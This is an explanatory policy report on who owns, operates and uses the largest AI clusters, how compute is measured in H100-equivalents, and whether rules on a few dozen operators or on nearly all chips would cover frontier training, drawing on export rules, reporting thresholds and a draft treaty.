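# Who Owns the Largest AI Clusters, and Whether Governing a Few Dozen Operators Would Cover Frontier Training

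## Who owns, runs and uses an AI cluster, and what governing its chips means

An AI cluster is a large set of specialised processors linked by a fast network so that they can all work on one computation. Companies use clusters to train AI models (adjusting a model's internal numbers until its output improves) and to run finished models for customers (inference). Most of the processors are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US firm Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design their own. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, finds that the "hyperscalers" (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle) own most of the world's AI computing power.

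People who want rules for the most capable AI systems are interested in these chips because they are physical objects. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world, while hardware stays where it is. If rules on a few dozen companies would cover nearly all the hardware that can train a leading model, regulators could leave everyone else alone. If not, the rules might have to apply to almost every advanced chip, including those in universities and start-ups. Whether a few dozen companies would be enough depends on who holds the chips, what counts as holding them, how one counts them, and what "cover" means.

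### Why frontier training needs so many linked chips

Frontier training, the training of the most capable models of the day, takes far more computation than one chip could finish in a practical amount of time. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, making it the largest known run when Epoch compiled the figure. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that most frontier training runs probably use. At that rate, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to do the same training. A hundred thousand would need about a month, and longer in practice because real runs never keep every chip at its peak.

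Developers can only partly make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and expects developers who reach that limit to add chips or connect more clusters.

The chips need a fast network because they split a single job. Each one holds part of the model or processes part of the data, and they must repeatedly pool their results before continuing. Slow links leave expensive chips idle. When Oracle (2025) announced a cluster design for up to 800,000 GPUs, it specified buildings within a two-kilometre radius to keep delays short. O'Gara and colleagues note that developers are keen to spread training over several distant sites, so this constraint may loosen.

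A frontier cluster is a set of linked chips large enough to train a frontier model, and that size keeps growing. *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* (Rahman) compares a Google run on 800 GPUs in 2016 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 16,384 H100s in 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that by March 2025 the leading system, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts (MW) of power. Epoch AI estimates that the record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a training run that was once at the frontier soon needs only a small share of the largest site's capacity. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could already do 23 such runs every month.

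### Four roles at one site in Texas

The company whose name is on a data centre may own none of the chips inside. A cluster has an owner, an operator, a user and a host, which may be different companies. The owner is the company that owns the chips. The operator runs the cluster day to day. The user runs its models on the cluster, often as a tenant. The host supplies the land, building and power.

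Different companies fill these roles at the Abilene, Texas, flagship site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. The site is on the Lancium Clean Campus, and Expansion Solutions reported that the energy company Lancium and the data-centre developer Crusoe set out to bring the campus online together. Crusoe, the host, announced that it would design, build and operate the first two buildings and lease them in full to one large tenant (Crusoe, 2024). The next year it extended the plan to eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts, with $15 billion from a joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure (Crusoe, 2025).

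Oracle took a 15-year lease on the Stargate site in Abilene, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake* quotes a report that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on Nvidia chips for the site.

Crusoe operates the facility in the sense that it keeps the building powered and cool. For rules on chips, however, the relevant operator is the company that runs the cluster, which is Oracle. When the first phase opened in September 2025, Crusoe (2025) described it as running on Oracle's cloud service, with hardware that Oracle had been delivering since June.

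O'Brien (2026) reported in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* that Crusoe is putting up two more buildings next door, on the same tract of land, for Microsoft. A rule that named Crusoe would cover both projects, but one that named only Oracle would miss Microsoft's.

Other sites combine the roles differently. On Epoch AI's list, Meta both owns and uses its Prometheus site. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, Indiana, and Anthropic uses them. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), a direct competitor.

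A cluster's owner and operator can also be different companies. Oracle now offers contracts in which the customer supplies the chips and Oracle runs them. Its co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, says this "bring-your-own hardware" lets the company expand without spending its own cash (Fortune, 2026). In June 2026 Oracle valued these contracts and those that customers prepay at a combined $75 billion, but it did not say how much of that involves chips it will never own.

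Even the term "owner" is slightly imprecise. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies without strict legal criteria, because developers and outside investors share ownership of some sites through joint ventures, including Meta's planned Hyperion site.

### The H100-equivalent

A plain count of chips would mislead, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, or H100e: the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a given stock of chips at peak 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI computes it like this:

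H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1.979 × 10^15)

By late 2025, Oracle had delivered more than 96,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips to Abilene, Converge Digest reported. Each GB200 peaks at about 5 × 10^15 operations a second, which makes it worth 2.53 H100e, the ratio in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that ratio, 96,000 chips are worth about 243,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate for the two buildings operating that December is 255,000 H100e, assuming 50,000 chips in each. Amazon's Trainium2 chip is worth only 0.66 H100e, so converting a count of Trainium2 chips to H100e lowers it.

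Two conventions make it easy to misjudge a cluster's computing power by a factor of two. Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", a mode that doubles the listed speed but does not apply to most work. And "GB200" is strictly the name of a unit with two GPUs, but people in the industry who speak of 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

The unit measures theoretical peak speed, not the speed a real job reaches. It also excludes memory and networking. It suits training better than inference, which often uses even lower-precision numbers. Figures in other number formats are not directly comparable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, for instance, projects performance in 16-bit operations. For governance, the biggest omission is probably location. A million H100e counts the same on one campus as across a thousand scattered server rooms, though only the campus is a frontier cluster.

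### Chips sold, chips in operation, and power

Ownership figures come from three quite different kinds of count.

The broadest estimate is of chips sold. Epoch AI bases it mainly on the revenue that Nvidia and other vendors book. It leaves out unsold stock and, in the figures for China, smuggled chips. Vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, so the chips may not be running yet. In its work on users, Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters, which is long in a market where the largest site doubles in size in seven months.

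Chips in operation are harder to see. Epoch AI compiles its database of individual sites from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Often it does not know which chips are in a building, so it estimates the power supply from the cooling equipment, sometimes by counting the fans on the roof, and then infers how many chips that power could run. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that the database covered 46 per cent of the world's working AI capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. This uncertainty also affects any estimate, based on the database, of the share of large clusters that a few companies hold.

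Estimating capacity still involves a lot of guesswork, even at Abilene, one of the best-documented sites. Epoch AI's estimate for 1 November 2026 is 1.019 million H100e across all eight buildings. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of them, and Epoch AI extrapolated the last two from the pace of earlier construction. Epoch AI had also counted half the site as working from late May, while Oracle said on 10 June that it had delivered 42 per cent.

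Companies tend to measure their clusters in power, but the figure may cover only the computing equipment (IT power) or the whole facility, including cooling and losses. Abilene, for example, has 824 MW of IT power and 1.2 GW of facility power. The computing capacity per megawatt also depends on the chip. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of IT power supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, but about 1,200 H100e if they are GB200s. This is why the power of the largest site at any given time has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while computing capacity has doubled every seven. Oracle (2026) reported one quarter's deliveries as both 850 MW and more than 300,000 GPUs, but neither figure can be converted to H100e without knowing the type of chip.

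Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will have 5.1 million H100e by the end of 2028, five times Abilene's capacity. Oracle does not expect to hand over the first of that capacity until the first half of 2027.

### What regulators could do to a chip

A chip governance measure is any rule or device that applies to AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 of them by how ready they are. The division that matters most for coverage is between measures that work on chips already in the racks and measures that a manufacturer has to build in. These can apply to installed chips:

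- Reporting: companies tell a government what clusters they have or what they train. A 2023 US order required this for clusters above 10^20 operations a second (about 50,000 H100e) with fast internal networking. A later order revoked it in January 2025.
- Provider records and customer checks: cloud companies already log chip-hours, hardware types and power draw for billing. They could pass these on to a regulator, verify who their customers are, and cut off those who break the rules.
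- Inspection and power monitoring: inspectors visit the site, or regulators watch its electricity use. Power readings can reveal a large cluster but cannot on their own show that it is training AI.
- Registration: a registry gives each chip an identity and follows it from factory to scrapyard. Owners could declare chips they already have, though a regulator would have less assurance that they had declared them all.
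- Location checks: a server in a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal can outrun light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. Software could do this on the H100; a version that resists serious tampering needs new hardware.

Regulators could do some metering, which means counting the operations a chip performs, with the performance counters already in the H100. But Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and Ansari thinks they are weak against an owner who wants to cheat. Tamper-resistant meters would have to be built in at manufacture. The same is true of limits on how many chips can link together at full speed, and of off-switches, including licences that expire and leave the chip slow or disabled until a regulator renews them. Ansari cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that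 it would take four more years before enough chips carried them.

For the next several years, the usable measures mostly depend on companies filing reports, keeping records or allowing inspections, and each extra company adds work for the regulator. With built-in devices, a chipmaker could put the same circuit in every chip it sells, so covering small buyers would cost little more than covering large ones, but older chips would not be covered.

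### Three things a rule can cover

Chip governance measures can apply only to the largest operators or sites (targeted coverage) or to nearly all advanced AI chips, whoever holds them (broad coverage). Arguments over which to choose often go wrong because "cover most of it" can mean most of the chips, most of the clusters able to train a frontier model, or most of the frontier training that actually takes place.

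The share of chips a rule covers can differ greatly from the share of frontier clusters it covers. A country might have a million H100e, with 200,000 in one linked cluster and the rest in server rooms holding a few hundred each. If frontier work needs a cluster as large as the linked one, a rule on that cluster would cover the country's only frontier cluster but just 20 per cent of its chips, while a rule on the server rooms would cover the other 80 per cent of the chips and no frontier cluster.

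The real world is somewhat lopsided in this way. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, by which time Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million. A great many AI chips were therefore used for other work, and the three companies used much of the computing power they had to serve customers.

Covering every frontier cluster might still not cover all frontier training, because a developer could pool several smaller clusters that fall below the threshold or rent a large one abroad. Covering nine out of ten frontier clusters might achieve very little if the next leading model is being trained on the tenth. Of the three shares, the share of training is closest to what the rules are for, but it is also the hardest to measure. Epoch AI often cannot establish who uses a data centre, or how much of it they use, because the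 companies keep their arrangements secret.

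## The case for governing a few dozen large operators

AI chips are common, but frontier clusters are rare, and supporters of targeted coverage build on that difference. The strongest version of their argument has four premises:

1. Training a frontier model takes a very large cluster.
2. Only a few dozen companies have one.
3. Governments can find those companies and have legal power over them.
4. Regulators can apply useful measures at those companies' sites.

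Rules on a short list of operators cover most of the world's frontier training capacity if all four premises are true, but they may not if any one is false. Each premise needs different evidence.

| Premise | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|
| Frontier training takes a very large cluster | Whether developers can spread a run over smaller or distant sites, and how long the largest runs keep growing |
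| A few dozen companies have one | Counts of chips and sites by owner, including the hyperscalers' share (about 71 per cent on Epoch AI's estimate); the arrival of bitcoin miners and specialist clouds |
| Those companies are visible and within legal reach | Chinese operators; the conditions on chip sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia |
| Measures work at their sites | Whether a rule on the owner reaches the user, and whether anyone can tell training from inference inside one company's holdings |

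### Why large runs are cheap to police

Inspecting for frontier training runs is affordable because the runs are so large. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how a government could check compliance with rules on large runs. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) Each chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, would pause the chip at random moments and log a fingerprint of the piece of the model in its memory. The chip's owner would record the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model for every training run. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips for tampering and test whether the recorded runs could have produced the fingerprints.

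A frontier run occupies thousands of chips, and the inspectors need to catch only one of them. Shavit's formula for the number to inspect is:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)] × (Tm ÷ T), where q = (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))

Here s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period, p is the desired chance of catching the run, and Tm and T are the lengths in days of the monitoring period and the run. The chance that a chip picked at random holds evidence is q. Its first factor is the share of the owner's C chips that a run of H operations must have used, if each chip does a operations a day. Its second factor is the chance that a chip used in the run logged at least one fingerprint, if such chips log an average of f a day.

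Shavit's settings are a 90 per cent chance of detection, a 30-day period and one fingerprint every ten days. With these settings, and a run that uses a small part of the chip stock, the formula gives roughly 885 × C ÷ D inspections a year, where C is the number of chips in the stock and D is the number of chip-days the run needs. Doubling the size of the run halves the number of inspections. In a stock of ten million chips, catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take 2.43 million inspections a year. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations would take about 6,000, and one of 1.3 × 10^28 only 58.

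Assuming that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could police runs of 10^25 operations worldwide, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Frontier runs have since grown. For a run the size of Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^26 operations, and a stock of 13 million H100e, the formula gives about 2,000 checks a year, which two inspectors could do.

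Shavit's scheme, however, covers more than a short list of companies. A small number of random inspections is enough only if inspectors know about all the chips, so he also wants a directory that tracks each data-centre AI chip from the factory to its current owner. He would exempt individual buyers only while they hold a small fraction of the total.

The scheme also depends on technology that did not exist in 2023. Many of the chips already sold lacked the security features it needs, and Shavit accepted that they would set a minimum size for the runs that inspectors could detect. He also had no proven way to catch a forged training record. His numbers are therefore better evidence about how inspection costs scale than about what a regulator could do next year.

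### Finding a cluster and cutting it off

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the fullest defence of the premise that governments can detect and regulate these clusters. They argue that computing hardware is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a few companies dominate its supply.

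Detectable means that a large cluster is hard to hide. A system with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 MW, not counting storage and cooling, and building the site requires permits and a large power connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had more than 100 MW of capacity in 2023. Excludable means that whoever holds a chip can stop other people using it, if necessary by unplugging it, which is impossible with an algorithm once it is public. Quantifiable means that a regulator can count the chips and look up their speed.

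Regulators have reason to concentrate on training, even though most AI computing power goes to running finished models. Running one copy of a model might take only a few dozen chips, and once its developer has released it or a thief has stolen it, copies can run in places no regulator knows about. Before then, the model has to be trained on a very large cluster, where a regulator has a chance to act.

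Their own caveats are fairly serious. Satellite images can show where a data centre is but not what it is computing, and most large data centres contain general-purpose hardware. An owner could also hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, though that would probably cost much more.

Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that a few cloud providers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, controlled most of the data centres outside China that could train large models. Leaving out China is a large gap in any account of worldwide ownership. xAI and Oracle also soon built up clusters of their own. The list of operators was still short, but a law that named the companies on it in early 2024 would have been out of date within about a year.

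In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same work, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues disclose that several of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI and say it is healthy to be suspicious for that reason. The suspicion is reasonable, since critics say that such rules entrench the largest firms.

The summary also acknowledges that some dangerous models do not need a large cluster. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Rules strict enough to cover a harmful model trained with that little compute would also cover many harmless ones. Better algorithms and chips also keep reducing the cost of reaching any given level of ability. The summary responds that as long as bigger training runs produce better models, a small number of developers will probably build the most capable ones. Governing a few operators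 therefore gives society some time to deal with dangers that first appear at the frontier, but it does much less about a danger that appeared two years ago and that a modest cluster can now reproduce.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Most AI developers rent their chips, so a regulator who knows only a cluster's owner knows little about what is running on it. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud companies do part of the regulator's work. Governments already use private firms this way. Banks verify their customers' identities and keep payment records, and airlines check passengers and refuse to carry some of them.

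In the proposal, a cloud company would protect its customers' models from theft, keep records of who used how much computing power, verify what customers told the regulator, and sometimes cut off a customer who broke the rules. One provider typically serves several AI developers, so the regulator has fewer companies to deal with. The provider can also screen customers by size and report only the largest to the regulator. There are also far fewer companies that can support frontier work than there are banks.

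Providers can use billing records to estimate roughly how many operations a customer could have performed, without looking at the customer's code or data. They multiply the peak speed of the customer's chips by the hours billed and by a plausible rate of use. Reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes tens of thousands of H100s, so few customers of any provider come close. Providers could not use this method to find out what data a developer trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

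Some customers would try to cheat. A developer could train part of a model with one provider and part with another, staying below the reporting threshold at each, much as criminals split up bank transfers. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to measure each customer's rate of computing use as well as the total. A customer with enough chips for a reportable run would then stand out even if it switched providers halfway through.

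The comparison with banks fails when the cloud company and the AI developer are the same firm, as at Meta's Prometheus site. Heim and colleagues would close the legal loophole by applying the same duties to a company's internal use. But the company would then be checking itself, and the regulator would lose the independent source of information that made the idea attractive. The regulator would probably need its own inspections or meters for such companies.

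### What a short list saves

In 2025 O'Gara and colleagues argued that it is "both more feasible and more desirable" for governance to concentrate on large developers than on the many start-ups and academics who use AI hardware. They wrote that only a handful of companies are at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

The same year, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, applied the argument to agreements between countries, on the grounds that fewer parties have to agree when few companies have the hardware. Under the system it describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider would check the notice before giving access to the chips. At first the system would cover only large training runs. The brief cites both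 Sastry and colleagues and Heim and colleagues, so it is better evidence that the idea has spread than that it is right.

The most obvious advantage of governing only a few dozen large operators is that it takes regulators less work. A visit to one large campus can cover hundreds of thousands of chips, while registering a university's server room takes some effort and yields almost no information about frontier training.

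Governing a short list also intrudes on fewer people. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, argue that identity checks on direct buyers of large amounts of cloud computing would place almost no privacy burden on consumers. A broader US proposal from the same period would have made cloud companies verify all their foreign customers. Heim and colleagues report that critics said it would invade privacy and make US providers less competitive while doing little against cyberattacks. They limit their own scheme to frontier work.

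This advantage is easy to overstate, though. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips made in 2023, so even a rule on every one of them would not affect phones or laptops. A short list of operators spares mainly researchers, start-ups and smaller firms.

The last advantage is speed, because reports, records and inspections work with chips that are already installed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also suggests fitting existing hardware with tamper-detecting power meters and devices that monitor traffic between chips. These would give some idea of how heavily the chips were being used and how they were exchanging data, but not of what they were computing. Someone has to install and maintain the devices at each site, which is manageable for a few dozen companies and much harder for thousands.

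For measures built into the chip, expert estimates in the brief run from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposed rule

The closest attempt to put this into law was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). It told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. Under a separate requirement, developers had to report their largest models, including their security measures and safety test results. At a site like Abilene, Oracle would have reported the cluster and OpenAI the model. The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

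Commerce began with a mandatory survey of companies in January 2024. In September it proposed permanent quarterly reporting, with slightly different thresholds (Federal Register, 2024).

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Commerce's proposed rule (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster's peak speed | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second, without sparsity |
| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
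| Location | A single data centre | No single-site condition, but "data center networking" must link the machines |
| Training run | Over 10^26 operations; over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Over 10^26 operations; biological models left to a separate survey |

Companies would have emailed the Commerce Department their plans for the next six months every quarter, then answered its questions within 30 days. The rule would have applied to US companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States.

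Commerce expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. The range began at zero partly because all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold.

This is the closest thing to an official count of the short list, and it is well under a few dozen. But it covers only companies within US jurisdiction, and it depends heavily on where Commerce set the threshold. Heim and colleagues thought the cluster threshold in the 2023 order was too high to catch every cluster that could train a frontier model. The arithmetic supports them. If the chips achieve 34 per cent of their peak speed, the rate Heim and colleagues assume in an example, a cluster 38 per cent as fast as the threshold could perform 10^26 operations in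 90 days. The order would not have required the cluster's owner to report, although it would have required the developer to.

Two years later, the threshold looks low. About 20,000 GB200 chips, with roughly 42 MW of IT power, now reach it, and Abilene exceeds it about 20 times over. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more companies every year. Commerce planned to update it and noted that doing so might limit how many more companies the rule affected. Updating it is sensible, but it means the list can stay short partly by definition, even if many more companies own clusters that would have been at the frontier in 2024.

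Neither measure lasted. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked the underlying order two months later, before quarterly reporting had begun. Commerce had promised to keep companies' answers to the 2024 survey confidential, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether the survey reached every company it was meant to cover.

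### Proposals since then

Later measures have attached duties to exports, federal land or models. None of those described below would require a company to report a cluster simply because it has one.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that providers could obtain more in exchange for meeting strict security standards and reporting to the US government. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that spring.

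Another order from January 2025 offered companies federal land for frontier data centres. In return, they would have had to give the government access to their models for national security purposes and report who was investing, according to PolicyRisk's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*. A company could avoid these conditions by building on private land, and President Trump revoked the order in July 2025.

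The European Union's AI Act also uses a computing threshold, but it places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield estimated that this threshold covered three or four systems in early 2024, so it also produces a short list, though of developers instead of chip owners.

In early 2026 Commerce drafted an export rule that tied licences to the buyer's planned computing capacity and treated shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs separately (Tom's Hardware, *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*). The draft again regulated by size, but Commerce withdrew it in March. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration (Freifeld, 2026). Commerce had said a week earlier that it was debating new rules that would not resemble Biden's.

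## The case for covering almost all AI chips

Any rule with a size threshold leaves smaller owners alone, and people who favour broad coverage think those owners hold too much computing power to ignore. Even a small share of a huge stock can be a lot of chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of that. A rule on those five would have missed 5.8 million H100e, over three times what OpenAI was using then. (The comparison is slightly generous to the argument, since some of the chips sold were not yet running.)

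### How few chips have to escape

Covering more owners leaves fewer chips uncovered, but those chips could still do a lot of training. The table gives the time they would need for a training run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 operations. It assumes that someone could link every uncovered chip and run them all at 34 per cent of peak speed, the rate Heim and colleagues assumed in their example.

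| Share of the 20 million H100e covered | H100e left out | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 5.8 million | 1.5 days |
| 90% | 2 million | 4 days |
| 99% | 200,000 | 43 days |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 14 months |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method of checking that depends on the same kind of sum. In "compute accounting", a data centre keeps a record of what its chips did and inspectors check the record. The data centre then has to show that the chip-hours still unexplained are too few for a forbidden run. Applied to the whole world, the test is:

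U < R ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 × u × t)

U is the number of unaccounted-for H100e, R is the size of the forbidden run in operations, u is the fraction of peak speed the chips achieve, and t is the time available in seconds. For a run the size of Grok 4's, with a year available and chips running at 34 per cent of peak, U is about 24,000 H100e, or 0.12 per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025. On this test, both 71 per cent and 95 per cent coverage are far too low.

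Supporters of targeted coverage can reasonably reply that nobody could link all 5.8 million of those chips. Many belong to other large companies that a regulator could easily find, including SpaceXAI, specialist clouds such as CoreWeave and the big Chinese technology firms, which is why the supporters' list has a few dozen names instead of five. The remaining chips are scattered, and without fast links they are of little use for frontier training.

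This deals with most of the 5.8 million, but it is less convincing about the last per cent or so. At 2.53 H100e each, fewer than 10,000 GB200 chips make up 24,000 H100e, and they would fit in one data centre with about 20 MW of IT power. A regulator that did not track smaller owners could easily miss one of them building it. Public data would not help much, since Epoch AI estimates that its database of sites misses about half of the working capacity.

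### Where the work would go

A rule can also change where people train. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to stay in a few large data centres if nobody restricts them. If governments banned such runs, anyone who broke the ban would have a reason to hide, perhaps by splitting a run across many sites of around 5,000 chips. Twelve such sites full of H100s could do a run the size of Grok 4's in under five months, ignoring the time lost to slow connections. The chips at each site would draw a little over 6 MW, a tiny fraction of Abilene's power.

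Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors might have to monitor even relatively small data centres. They also prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because chips come through a narrow supply chain and a covert site may be hard to spot. However, they are considering evasion by governments with a great deal of money and skill. A company answerable to its own country's courts would find it much harder to evade monitoring.

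How much work moves must also depend on how burdensome the rule is. Complying with the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have taken each company about 330 hours a year, and nobody would break up a billion-dollar cluster to avoid that. A ban gives companies a stronger reason to move work. The best evidence comes from US export controls, which try to deny Chinese firms the most advanced chips altogether. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Huang said at the same hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

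The US government has responded by covering more. A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires overseas data centres to get a US licence if they supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to firms headquartered in China (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Data centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027. An H100 scores 15,824 on the usual US measure of processing performance, so the limit is probably about 760 H100s. The cluster threshold in the 2023 executive order was more than 60 times higher.

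These cases show that people will go to a lot of trouble to get around a rule that denies them chips. They are weaker evidence that companies would evade a rule that only required them to report chips they already own or let inspectors in.

### An agreement with a limit of 16 chips

The most detailed plan for near-total coverage comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They think AI companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, and want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

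The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could still run existing models but could use no more than 10^23 operations to train them further.

To enforce this, the treaty would put nearly every AI chip under observation. Any cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents would have to be in a declared, monitored site. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, worked together on a job, or were in machines connected at more than 25 gigabits a second. Three ordinary servers in one building, with eight H100s each, would exceed the limit with 24 chips.

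Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, bring them into declared sites and hand over a register of locations, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Private companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were, but the owner of a small cluster might have to send it to a larger site and use it remotely.

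The limit of 16 comes mainly from the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed. Sixteen H100s would then take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just inside the limit could therefore do a small run easily, but a forbidden one would be very slow.

The limit was set at 16 H100s partly because that many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would own enough to break the rule by accident. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. They call the limit of 16 "challenging" and say it might still have to come down to eight.

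The limit of 16 H100e looks extreme partly because the treaty covers much more than frontier training. Its ban starts at 1/500 of the computation used to train Grok 4, and developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025. The same calculation for a run the size of Grok 4's gives a limit of 8,000 H100e. Even that limit would need some adjustment to account for people who pool several clusters, but it would not affect most universities and start-ups.

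Scher and colleagues set the ban so low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. They cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100e would have to drop to one H100e in about two and a half years to give the same protection. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms. Broad coverage of chips would not work for long without this second restriction, which is very controversial.

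### Objections to the agreement

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips matter because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever share of the total they make up. They are responding to the objection that new chips will soon outnumber old ones, so governments could monitor new production and let the existing stock wear out.

Whether almost all AI chips need to be covered depends on the risk in question. If the worry is the most capable model of the day, old chips matter less as the frontier advances. If the worry is any model that reaches a fixed level of ability, old chips become more dangerous every year, because better algorithms let the same chips do more. Scher and colleagues worry about a fixed level, which explains why the share of chips covered does not reassure them.

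Their own standard makes enforcement look very hard, though. They think it is feasible to bring "the majority of AI chips" into monitored sites, but by the reasoning above a majority is far from enough, since even 1 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 was 200,000 H100e. They would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to find the rest, and they admit that a government could undermine the search in its own country. A hidden network of small clusters would be slow and awkward to use, but it would not need to be very big to evade a ban set at 10^24 operations.

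Another problem is the burden on harmless owners. Scher and colleagues do not think requiring owners to move a small cluster and use it remotely is especially onerous, because cloud customers already work that way. But it might be onerous for a hospital that bought its own servers to keep patient records in the building.

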